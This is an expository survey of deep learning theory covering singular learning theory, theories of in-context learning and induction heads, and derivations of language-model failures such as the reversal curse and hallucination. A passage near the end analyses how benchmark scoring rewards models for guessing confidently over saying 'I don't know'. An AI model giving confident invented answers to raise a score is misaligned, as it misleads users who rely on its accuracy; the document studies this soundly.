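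A critic in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* finds it strange to study generalisation by assuming unlimited data, because generalisation means guessing correctly after seeing only a little data. A proponent answers that such approximations are highly successful across applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show where they work. The critic replies that calculation could also settle some cases, guesses that Bayesian learning with large networks generalises correctly well before the leading terms dominate, and invites the proponent to put the opposite guess on record.

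In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises the related problem that exact redundancy is fragile. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² strictly has λ = 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But the first term dominates until w falls below 0.01, and the loss at that point is only 0.00000002. With n samples, a Bayesian learner typically explores settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, so it would need about 50 million samples before the second term mattered most. With less data, the model behaves as if λ were 1/4.

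Vaintrob argues that real networks are full of near-redundancies like this, with no clear gap between the weights that matter and those that don't. He also says that the measured λ̂ does not change with n as the theory predicts. He still values the measurements and reports that λ̂ tracked the difference between memorising and generalising networks in modular addition. But he would call such results thermodynamic, because they rely on general links between statistics and physics rather than on Watanabe's limit.

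The estimator has other difficulties. Its value depends on settings the researcher chooses. λ is also defined only at a minimum, but Hoogland and colleagues estimate it throughout training. Estimates at some highly redundant points in the toy model were negative, which a true λ can't be, though they still ranked the solutions correctly. Researchers can check the estimator against networks whose coefficients are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks among these and derives an upper limit on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer. Hoogland and colleagues cite such a check by Lau's group as successful, but accurate estimates in networks with known coefficients don't guarantee accurate ones in a language model.

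### Will the gap close?

Skalse doesn't regard the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as a serious objection. He is one of Mingard's co-authors and relies on their experiment for his own explanation. The proponent in the 2026 exchange is more cautious and says that singular learning theory doesn't explain why SGD generalises. The proponent still expects researchers to find that the posterior probabilities of different regions largely govern where SGD goes, but adds that "that work remains in the future".

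Grokking shows that the posterior can't be the whole explanation. The posterior depends on the data, the prior and the architecture, but not on how long training has lasted. It is therefore the same when a network has just memorised half of an addition table as when the network generalises thousands of steps later. Even if the posterior correctly predicts the final solution, the delay has to come from the path gradient descent takes to reach it.

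## Learning from examples in the prompt

Singular learning theory applies Bayesian statistics to a network's weights. Theorists have also applied Bayesian ideas to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without any change to its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt with three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On its own, the last line could just as well continue with "a physicist", but the two examples point to a nationality.

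Learning from examples in the prompt interests theorists because OpenAI never explicitly trained GPT-3 to do it. It is also convenient to study, since small networks can do it on artificial tasks for which researchers can calculate the best possible answer. However, a full derivation would have to start from next-token training on ordinary text, and most theories do not.

### Inferring the task

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so its next word is easier to predict once it is clear what kind of document it is. In their theory, each training document has a hidden "concept", which sets the probabilities with which one kind of word follows another. A perfect predictor of such documents has to average over the concepts:

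p(next word | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Suppose there are only two concepts, equally likely beforehand, and each example in the prompt is three times as probable under the right one. After one example the right concept has probability 3/4, and after four it has probability 81/82, about 99 per cent. The predictor then continues the prompt almost entirely according to that concept, without any change to its weights.

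However, prompts don't look like training documents. Biographies rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such unnatural joins may favour the wrong concept. If each join could favour it by up to a factor of two, every example would still favour the right concept by a factor of at least 1.5. If the joins could favour it by a factor of four, there would be no such guarantee. Xie and colleagues proved more generally that when the evidence within each example outweighs the possible error from the joins, the predictor's error approaches the lowest possible value as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

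The proof assumes that the model has fitted the training distribution exactly (question 1) and that the prompt's concept occurred in training. It does not rely on gradient descent or the transformer architecture.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. They used these to train transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture that reads one token at a time. Both learned in context, and accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. When the researchers changed the training data (question 4) to a single concept, or to documents with random transitions between words, extra examples no longer helped. This is good evidence that the mixture of concepts matters in this setting.

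Other results fell outside the theory. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, an LSTM reached 96 per cent accuracy and a 16-layer transformer 85 per cent, although the transformer had slightly lower loss on new documents. The theory can't explain this gap because it refers only to the training distribution. In-context learning also failed for concepts absent from the training documents. However, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several successors to the theory, including Bayesian work in which transformers handled new classes of function.

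### A test for Bayesian predictors

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests a property that a Bayesian predictor must have whenever the order of the data carries no information, as with patients in a clinical trial. After the predictor has seen results for 50 patients, its forecast for patient 51 must equal its forecast for patient 100, averaged over the imaginary results it could generate for patients 51 to 99. Imaginary results provide no new information, so they should not change the forecast on average.

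If all biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand and three of the first four tosses are heads, the probability of heads on the fifth toss is 2/3. If an imaginary fifth toss gives heads, the forecast for the sixth rises to 5/7, and if it gives tails, the forecast falls to 4/7. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average forecast is (2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 2/3, the same as before the imaginary toss. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property.

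Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models 50 simulated yes-or-no results and had them generate more. Over the next 25 results, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent over 100 generated results. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly in the main test, which used 50 generated numbers. In a task that described symptoms and diseases in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

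Failures over long runs are weak evidence against the Bayesian hypothesis, because a model that makes an error on 1 per cent of its steps has a 22 per cent chance of at least one error in 25 steps, but a 63 per cent chance in 100. Falck and colleagues kept most of their runs short for this reason, and still conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis. They note that they tested only simple synthetic data, and that extra training to follow instructions may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the yes-or-no data.

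The test used by Falck's group requires a model to treat the examples as interchangeable, but Xie's theory doesn't imply that it will. Order matters in ordinary documents, so a predictor fitted exactly to them may also respond to the order of examples in a prompt. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. The results from Falck's group therefore count against the claim that language models treat a list of examples as a statistician would, but not against every Bayesian account.

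The weaker claim is harder to test. Any next-token predictor assigns probabilities to whole sequences, so it behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over sequences. A theory that places no limits on the prior is therefore compatible with every model. To predict anything, a theorist has to specify the concepts and their probabilities in advance, which is easy for artificial documents but very hard for text from the web.

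### Gradient descent inside the network

The Bayesian account describes which answer a model should give but not how a transformer could compute it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that as a transformer processes the prompt, it internally trains a small implicit model by gradient descent on the examples, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

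Suppose a prompt contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), where each y is an unknown multiple w of x, followed by a new x. One step of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, starting from w = 0, gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for the new x is therefore

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ × x)

An attention layer computes something very similar. It derives a key and a value from each token in the context and a query from the current token, then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. In a standard transformer, a softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax, so the output is a multiple of Σ valueᵢ (keyᵢ × query). If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the query is the new x, and the multiple is η/N, the two formulas are identical.

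For example, take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.4. Gradient descent gives w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2 and predicts 6. In the attention layer, multiplying the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 gives weights of 3 and 6. The weighted values add up to 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives the same prediction, 6. The construction also works when x and y are lists of numbers, and each further layer can carry out another step of gradient descent.

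Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on a stream of random regression tasks. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. They also compared the weights, because two different algorithms could give the same predictions. After they corrected for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged. In this small case, training evidently found the constructed solution or something very close to it.

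The match became less direct in deeper networks, which did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these networks with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs to correct for curvature. For five layers, this required fitting a learning rate and a correction for each layer, ten numbers in all (question 2). *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on such tasks learn not gradient descent but a second-order method, which uses curvature throughout. Since the fitted variant also uses curvature, the two descriptions may be more similar than their names suggest, and a good fit to one isn't strong evidence against the other (question 5).

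### What a transformer can do and what training finds

According to Simon and colleagues, the earliest theoretical questions in machine learning were about expressivity, meaning which functions a model can represent. Constructing weights by hand shows that an architecture can represent a particular algorithm. But the same architecture can represent many others, and the construction doesn't show which one training will find. In modular addition, for instance, similar transformers can represent both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and training found one or the other depending on the form of attention.

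*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) makes the same point about in-context learning, that an algorithm needs particular weights, which training might not find. The second-order paper cites a proof that gradient descent is a global minimum for a single layer of linear attention, so no other weights for that layer achieve a lower loss. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this minimum, but experiments by von Oswald's group suggest that it can.

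Extending the findings about these networks to ordinary language models is a much larger step. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Von Oswald's networks were trained specifically to learn in context, on prompts full of regression examples. Language models acquire the ability without such deliberate training, which is why it was surprising.

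Shen and colleagues raise several objections to extending the theory to language models. The construction multiplies its output by η/N, so the weights would have to change with the number of examples, N, and η/N becomes infinite when there are none. At the size of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer near-zero entries. This second objection is weaker than it looks because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices matter, and storing the inputs in rotated coordinates would fill the matrices with non-zero entries without changing the computation.

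The order of the examples provides a better test. A gradient step that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order, but a language model's answers change when someone reorders the examples in its prompt. Some forms of gradient descent process examples one at a time, so their results also depend on order. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, however, in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than SGD or Adam.

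Shen and colleagues also directly compared LLaMA-7B's outputs when its prompt contained up to eight examples with its outputs after further training on the same examples by gradient descent. On a task of sorting news stories by topic, they compared the ten tokens that each method made most probable. The two methods agreed less with each other than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. Training on eight examples gave an accuracy of 42 per cent, and training on 512 gave 69 per cent.

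These results make it unlikely that prompting amounts to training the whole model on the examples, which some researchers had claimed. They are less decisive about whether the model performs gradient descent on an internal model, because nobody knows which weights would contain it. Shen and colleagues could only test plausible candidates, such as the value matrix of a single layer, and they conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". There is little direct evidence for it in models trained on ordinary text.

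### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, searched trained language models for the parts responsible for in-context learning. Their proposed mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again later. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" is marked as following "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the later head, called an induction head, attends to "Dursley" because of that mark and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

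The rule that induction heads follow doesn't depend on which words are involved, so researchers identify these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads help it predict the repetition. Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical, and that they account for most in-context learning in large models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models of many sizes, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in a narrow window early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times higher at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also got worse at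 predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, which is the mistake an induction head should cause.

One-layer models never formed induction heads or learned much in context. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues altered the attention mechanism so that each head could combine a token's key with that of the token before it, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer (question 4). With this change, one-layer models learned in context, and deeper models did so earlier in training. The researchers also disabled chosen parts of trained networks, a method called ablation. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the measured in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads.

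Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, and more theorists could usefully do the same. In the table below, MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and known mechanisms |
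| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

They had no ablations for their full-scale models, and in some cases only 15 snapshots of training. They also acknowledged that something else could have caused both changes in the large models. For example, the models might have learned at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would make many mechanisms besides induction heads possible.

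### Later ablations

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used ablations to compare induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

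On tasks with ten examples in the prompt, disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy, but some of those heads scored highly as function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the strongest function-vector heads intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy only about as much as disabling heads at random.

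Yin and Steinhardt disagreed with Olsson and colleagues mainly because they used a different measure. They tested how accurately a model performs a task after seeing examples. When they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. Both groups called what they measured "in-context learning", but an explanation of one quantity doesn't automatically explain the other.

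The type of task also matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used artificial token sequences, which a model can predict only by learning their structure from the context. Disabling the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, and severely impaired a model with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads may therefore be essential for continuing an unfamiliar pattern, even if a model can do without most of them on a familiar language task.

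Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps the model develop the more effective function-vector mechanism. This would help explain why accuracy on the example-based tasks started to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads emerged. However, some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Ablations on a finished model can't show whether it needed induction heads earlier, so Yin and Steinhardt propose removing them during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

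### Deriving the circuit from training

Ablations identify the parts a trained network uses, but they don't explain why gradient descent produced them. The training data is probably part of the explanation. Shen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Stephanie Chan and colleagues that traced in-context learning to properties of the data such as burstiness, the tendency of a word to recur soon after it has appeared. If "Dursley" appears once on a page, it is likely to appear again, so copying from the context lowers the loss. In text without such repetition, an induction head would be of little use. Xie and colleagues' experiment with a single concept also suggests that the data matters, since a model gains nothing from inferring the concept if there is only one.

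Knowing that a circuit would lower the loss isn't enough to predict whether gradient descent will find it, or how long that will take. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, using a minimal in-context task and a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, so 19 numbers describe the network at any point in training. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head.

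They studied the dynamics in those three dimensions and found that the time until an induction head forms grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the context should roughly quadruple that time. Unlike the hand-built constructions, this analysis covers the training process itself. It starts from a stated architecture and task and derives a quantitative claim that could have been wrong.

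The result covers only a small part of in-context learning in current models (question 6), because it concerns one circuit in a simplified network, while large models seem to rely more on function-vector heads for many tasks. Most repetitions in language models' training text are also probably close together, so a longer context may not make the relevant token much harder to find. To test whether the quadratic rule still holds, researchers could train language models that differ only in context length (512 or 1,024 tokens), first on ordinary text and then on text with the repetitions spread evenly across the context.

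## Deriving language-model errors: reversed facts, invented facts and rare answers

Theorists have also derived some of the mistakes that language models make. Deriving a mistake can test a theory better than deriving a success, because almost any theory of training is compatible with a network learning its task, but few imply that it will fail at something easy. One derivation is based on the individual steps of gradient descent, another on the statistics of the training text, and a third on the next-word objective alone.

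### Facts learned in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and trained GPT-3 further on sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact appeared in many wordings.

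| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on facts that put the name before the description, GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. This held for every size tested, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Models could supply the right name when the fact was in the prompt.

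GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry for real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. They also asked GPT-4 to name the celebrity only in cases where it had already named the parent correctly.

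### The derivation from gradient descent

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, traced the failure to the way gradient descent changes the weights. In the simplest version of their model, every name is a single token and one matrix Θ holds all the weights. The entry Θ_AB is the score of B as the next token when the input is A, and a softmax turns the scores in row A into probabilities. The loss on the training pair (A, B) is −log p(B | A), and its gradient is

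∂L/∂Θ_AB = p(B | A) − 1

∂L/∂Θ_Aj = p(j | A) for every other token j

∂L/∂Θ_ij = 0 for every row i except A

Suppose there are four tokens and all the scores start at zero, so every token has a probability of 25 per cent. One training step with a learning rate of 1 raises Θ_AB to 0.75 and lowers the other scores in row A to −0.25. The probability of B after A rises to 48 per cent. Row B still contains only zeros, so the probability of A after B is still 25 per cent, and more training on this pair won't change it.

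This version almost has the failure built in, because the two directions share no weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore also represented the tokens as random vectors that overlap slightly, so that training on one pair affects the others. They proved that, if the vectors have enough dimensions, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the reversed pair stays high. This holds even if the training data contain all the other pairs in both orders. They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer and found the same failure in a 24-layer transformer trained on artificial pairs.

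The argument also implies that if a model learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately, it can't go straight from A to C, because neither fact raises the score of C in row A. It can reach C by writing B first. Other researchers had already observed this, so the argument explains it after the fact, but it does so from the same premises, without adjustment.

### Blaming the objective

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, put the blame on the order in which a model learns to predict tokens. The probability of a text containing A and B can be written in two ways:

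p(A, B) = p(A) × p(B | A) = p(B) × p(A | B)

A next-token model trained on "A is B" learns p(A) and p(B | A), the two factors in the first product. It can fit both perfectly and still have the wrong value for p(A | B), because nothing in the loss requires the two products to agree. This shows only that the objective allows the failure, but Zhu and colleagues' calculation gives a reason why gradient descent would produce it.

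Both accounts imply that a model will learn the reverse direction only if something in training makes it better at predicting A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Models trained this way answered between 60 and 100 per cent of reversed questions correctly on three datasets. When the researchers never hid the name that came first, so that the model never had to predict it, accuracy fell to zero on all three.

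Names that span several tokens help to separate the accounts. If every name is one token, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorems, training on reversed text should fix the problem, because B then comes before A. But reversing real text word by word also turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", so the model learns to predict the surname first, while the question requires it to start with "Daphne". Kitouni and colleagues' account therefore implies that reversing text word by word will fail for long names, but that reversal will work if it keeps each name intact.

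Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, had already compared the two methods on artificial facts:

| Training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With reversal that keeps names intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kitouni and colleagues also changed the training objective while leaving the text in its original order. They hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trained a model to predict them. This model answered every question correctly in both directions. A next-token model trained on both the original text and its token-by-token reverse still scored zero on backward questions. These results show that the order of prediction matters even within a name. They don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' derivation,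 but show that it needs to be extended beyond single tokens.

### Breaking the curse without reversing anything

However, the objective can't be the whole explanation. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token training and never showed the model a fact in reverse. They added only statements that carry almost no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

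They expected this to help because of gradient descent's inductive bias. Their one-layer model stores its scores as the product of two matrices, so training favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the product's singular values. A simplified version with two people shows the effect. Rows are inputs and columns are outputs.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

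The fact that Alice's husband is Bob requires the top-right entry to be 1, and the near-empty statements require the diagonal entries to be 1. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 if x is 0, but only 2 if x is 1. Training is therefore biased toward x = 1, which links Bob back to Alice. Without the near-empty statements, the diagonal can be 0, and the norm is then smallest when x is also 0.

Ma and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, using 100 invented couples. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from zero to about 50 per cent. Ma's group derived this result from the learning rule, whereas Kitouni and colleagues' argument is consistent with it but gives no reason to expect it.

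The theory was less successful with the details. According to the one-layer analysis, "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" should work equally well, but only the second, which also hints that "wife" reverses "husband", helped the Llama model. The theory also doesn't explain why accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for one-token names but only 10 per cent for three-token names.

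Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that filling the gap in "___ is B" teaches a model to find A when B is on the right, whereas the reversed question puts B on the left. In their one-layer model, weights that don't depend on position store what B implies about A, and attention determines how strongly the model uses that information. Training on one arrangement can therefore help with the other, so the architecture matters as well as the masked training objective.

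Even when masked training works, the model may not store a fact in a single, reversible form. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart, as if the model had stored them separately. This is roughly what we would expect from Zhu and colleagues' matrix, which has a separate weight for each direction.

### Facts that appear only once

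A language model asked for an obscure person's birthday will often give a precise but wrong date. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a model whose probabilities match its training text must produce some of them. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule the way sums can. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example.

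The theorem relies on the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. Suppose the text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the text no longer gives that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is in the same position as the removed one, so about 20 per cent of new statements will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

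A calibrated model produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does. It therefore spends about 20 per cent of its birthday statements on people whose birthdays it has never seen, and guesses the right date about once in 365 times. About 19.9 per cent of its birthday statements are then false. In general,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − calibration error − small terms

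The small terms shrink as the training text grows and as false statements come to outnumber true ones. If the calibration error is 3 percentage points, the minimum in this example is about 17 per cent. The model may remember every birthday it saw once, but those birthdays matter because their number indicates how many others it never saw.

A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would avoid inventing any, but it would give zero probability to a fifth of the new statements, and its loss on each of those would be infinite. The same loss that makes the model good at predicting text therefore also pushes it to hallucinate.

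### Generating and classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing generation with classification. Any language model can serve as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the model seldom generated false statements, this classifier would seldom be wrong. So if true and false statements are hard to tell apart, the model must generate errors:

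generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − calibration error − a small term

A classifier could be tested on statements about people's birthdays, half giving the true date and half a random wrong one. For the 20 per cent of people whose birthdays never appeared in training, a stated date is equally likely to be true or false, so every classifier is wrong half the time. These errors make up 10 per cent of the whole test, and doubling that gives the earlier figure of 20 per cent.

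This derivation relies very little on gradient descent. Kalai and colleagues argue only that training should leave a model roughly calibrated, because otherwise scaling its high probabilities up or down together could lower its loss. The bound holds for any calibrated learner, including one that isn't a neural network. That generality makes the bound robust, but it also means the theorem can't explain how a particular network comes to invent a particular date.

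*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also retrodicts that modern language models hallucinate more than older ones based on three-word sequences, although both learn from similar text. The older models are much less well calibrated about facts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports an intervention (question 4). The experiments varied the share of facts that appeared once in the training data, and hallucination rose with that share. Repeating a small part of the training data made the models less calibrated and reduced hallucination, as the bound allows.

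### The separate claim about scoring

Kalai and colleagues also try to explain why hallucinations persist after developers train models to be helpful and accurate. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday gets 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than answering "I don't know". If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

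The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause hallucination. For that to be true, developers must also select or train models for high benchmark scores, and this pressure must be strong enough to change how models answer. Neither claim follows from the theorem. Researchers could test them by giving two copies of a model the same further training under different scoring rules.

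Alongside the paper, OpenAI published results for two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone puts the older model first. The comparison shows that a model can make far fewer errors by abstaining, but the two models differ in too many ways to show why one abstains more.

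### Objections to the hallucination theorem

A model that answers only the questions it can answer correctly, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates, as Kalai and colleagues themselves point out. It isn't calibrated as a predictor of text, but its users may not mind. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* refers only to calibrated models, though it is easy to misread as a claim that hallucination is inevitable.

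Calibration can also be a strong or a weak condition depending on how one groups the statements, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* explains. If all statements are in one group, even a model that gives every statement the same probability counts as calibrated, while very fine groups require the model to match the real distribution almost everywhere. Kalai and Vempala admit that their measure is computationally intractable for many models, which makes the bound hard to check on a commercial system.

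A more damaging objection is that the theorem doesn't explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Books and articles usually appear in the training text more than once, so invented references are compatible with the theorem but don't follow from it. It doesn't cover arithmetic errors either. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models hallucinate for many reasons "beyond pure statistics", and that the bound may not apply when documents contain several facts.

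### Improbable answers

The third derivation starts from the next-word objective alone. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict internet text will do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability shouldn't matter. They also expected it to do better on common tasks and with probable inputs.

The reasoning is Bayesian, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The probability of an answer depends on how well it fits the question and on how common it is:

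p(answer | question) ∝ p(question | answer) × p(answer)

Suppose a model is decoding a message in a simple cipher, and its imperfect decoding favours the right word over a similar one by 10 to 1. If the two words are equally common, the model will probably choose correctly. But if the right word is 100 times rarer than the other, the odds become 10 to 1 against it.

A flawless decoder would rule out the wrong word, so the frequencies would make no difference. The prediction therefore needs a second premise, that the model is unsure how to do the task (question 1). The objective doesn't imply this, since a perfect next-word predictor would also decode ciphers perfectly.

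McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a cipher. It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13 per cent when the answer was an improbable sequence of words, although the decoding procedure was the same. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at an equally simple calculation that people rarely need.

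This is a good result on question 3, because the researchers worked out where the model should fail before testing it. It is weaker on question 5, because people also find it easier to decode a meaningful sentence than a random string of words, and a model trained to fill in hidden words should show the same effect. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that models rely on the frequencies in their training text, but it doesn't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. A stricter test would train two models on texts with different common words and check whether their errors differed accordingly.

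In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it still did better, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable.

### Failures that shrink

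All three failures are less visible in recent systems than they were in 2023, but this doesn't necessarily refute the derivations. Each derivation predicts a failure under certain conditions, and developers have changed some of those conditions.

| Failure | Main premises | Changes that can hide it | Result that would count against the derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | Next-token training on a fact in one order, then an immediate answer | Text in both orders, search, step-by-step reasoning | The same model reverses new facts without such help |
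| Invented facts | A calibrated model and arbitrary facts | Abstaining, search | None for the theorem itself, though its premises may not apply |
| Improbable answers | Training on natural text and an imperfect grasp of the task | Training on reasoning | The probability of the answer makes no difference where the model is still unreliable |

The reversal curse persists under ordinary next-token training. In experiments from 2026, Ma's group found accuracy near zero on reversed facts in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, and Coda-Forno's group found the same in a Gemma model with 4 billion. Both models are small by current standards, but Berglund and colleagues had found no improvement with size up to 175 billion weights. Larger training sets contain more facts in both orders, though Golovneva and colleagues point out that many rare facts still appear in only one. A search tool puts the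 fact in the prompt, where models can reverse it. To identify a celebrity from the mother's name, a model that reasons at length can also list several celebrities and recall each one's mother in the direction it learned.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the training data and still required an immediate answer. Their result refutes the broad claim that next-token models can't learn to reverse a fact without seeing it reversed, but not the theorems of Zhu and colleagues, whose training data contained no such statements.

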